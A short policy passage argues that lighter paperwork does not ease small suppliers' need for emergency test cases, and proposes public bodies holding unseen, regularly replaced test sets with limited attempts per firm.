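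Simpler forms reduce the cost of paperwork but not the number of trials needed. A supplier with ten employees needs as many emergency cases for testing as one with ten thousand. A start-up may have no hospital willing to provide these cases, while a large supplier already has its customers' records. Lowering the evidence required of small firms would leave their patients with less protection. It would be better for public bodies to hold test cases that no supplier has seen and run every firm's tool on them at a low price. They would need to replace the cases regularly and limit each firm's attempts.
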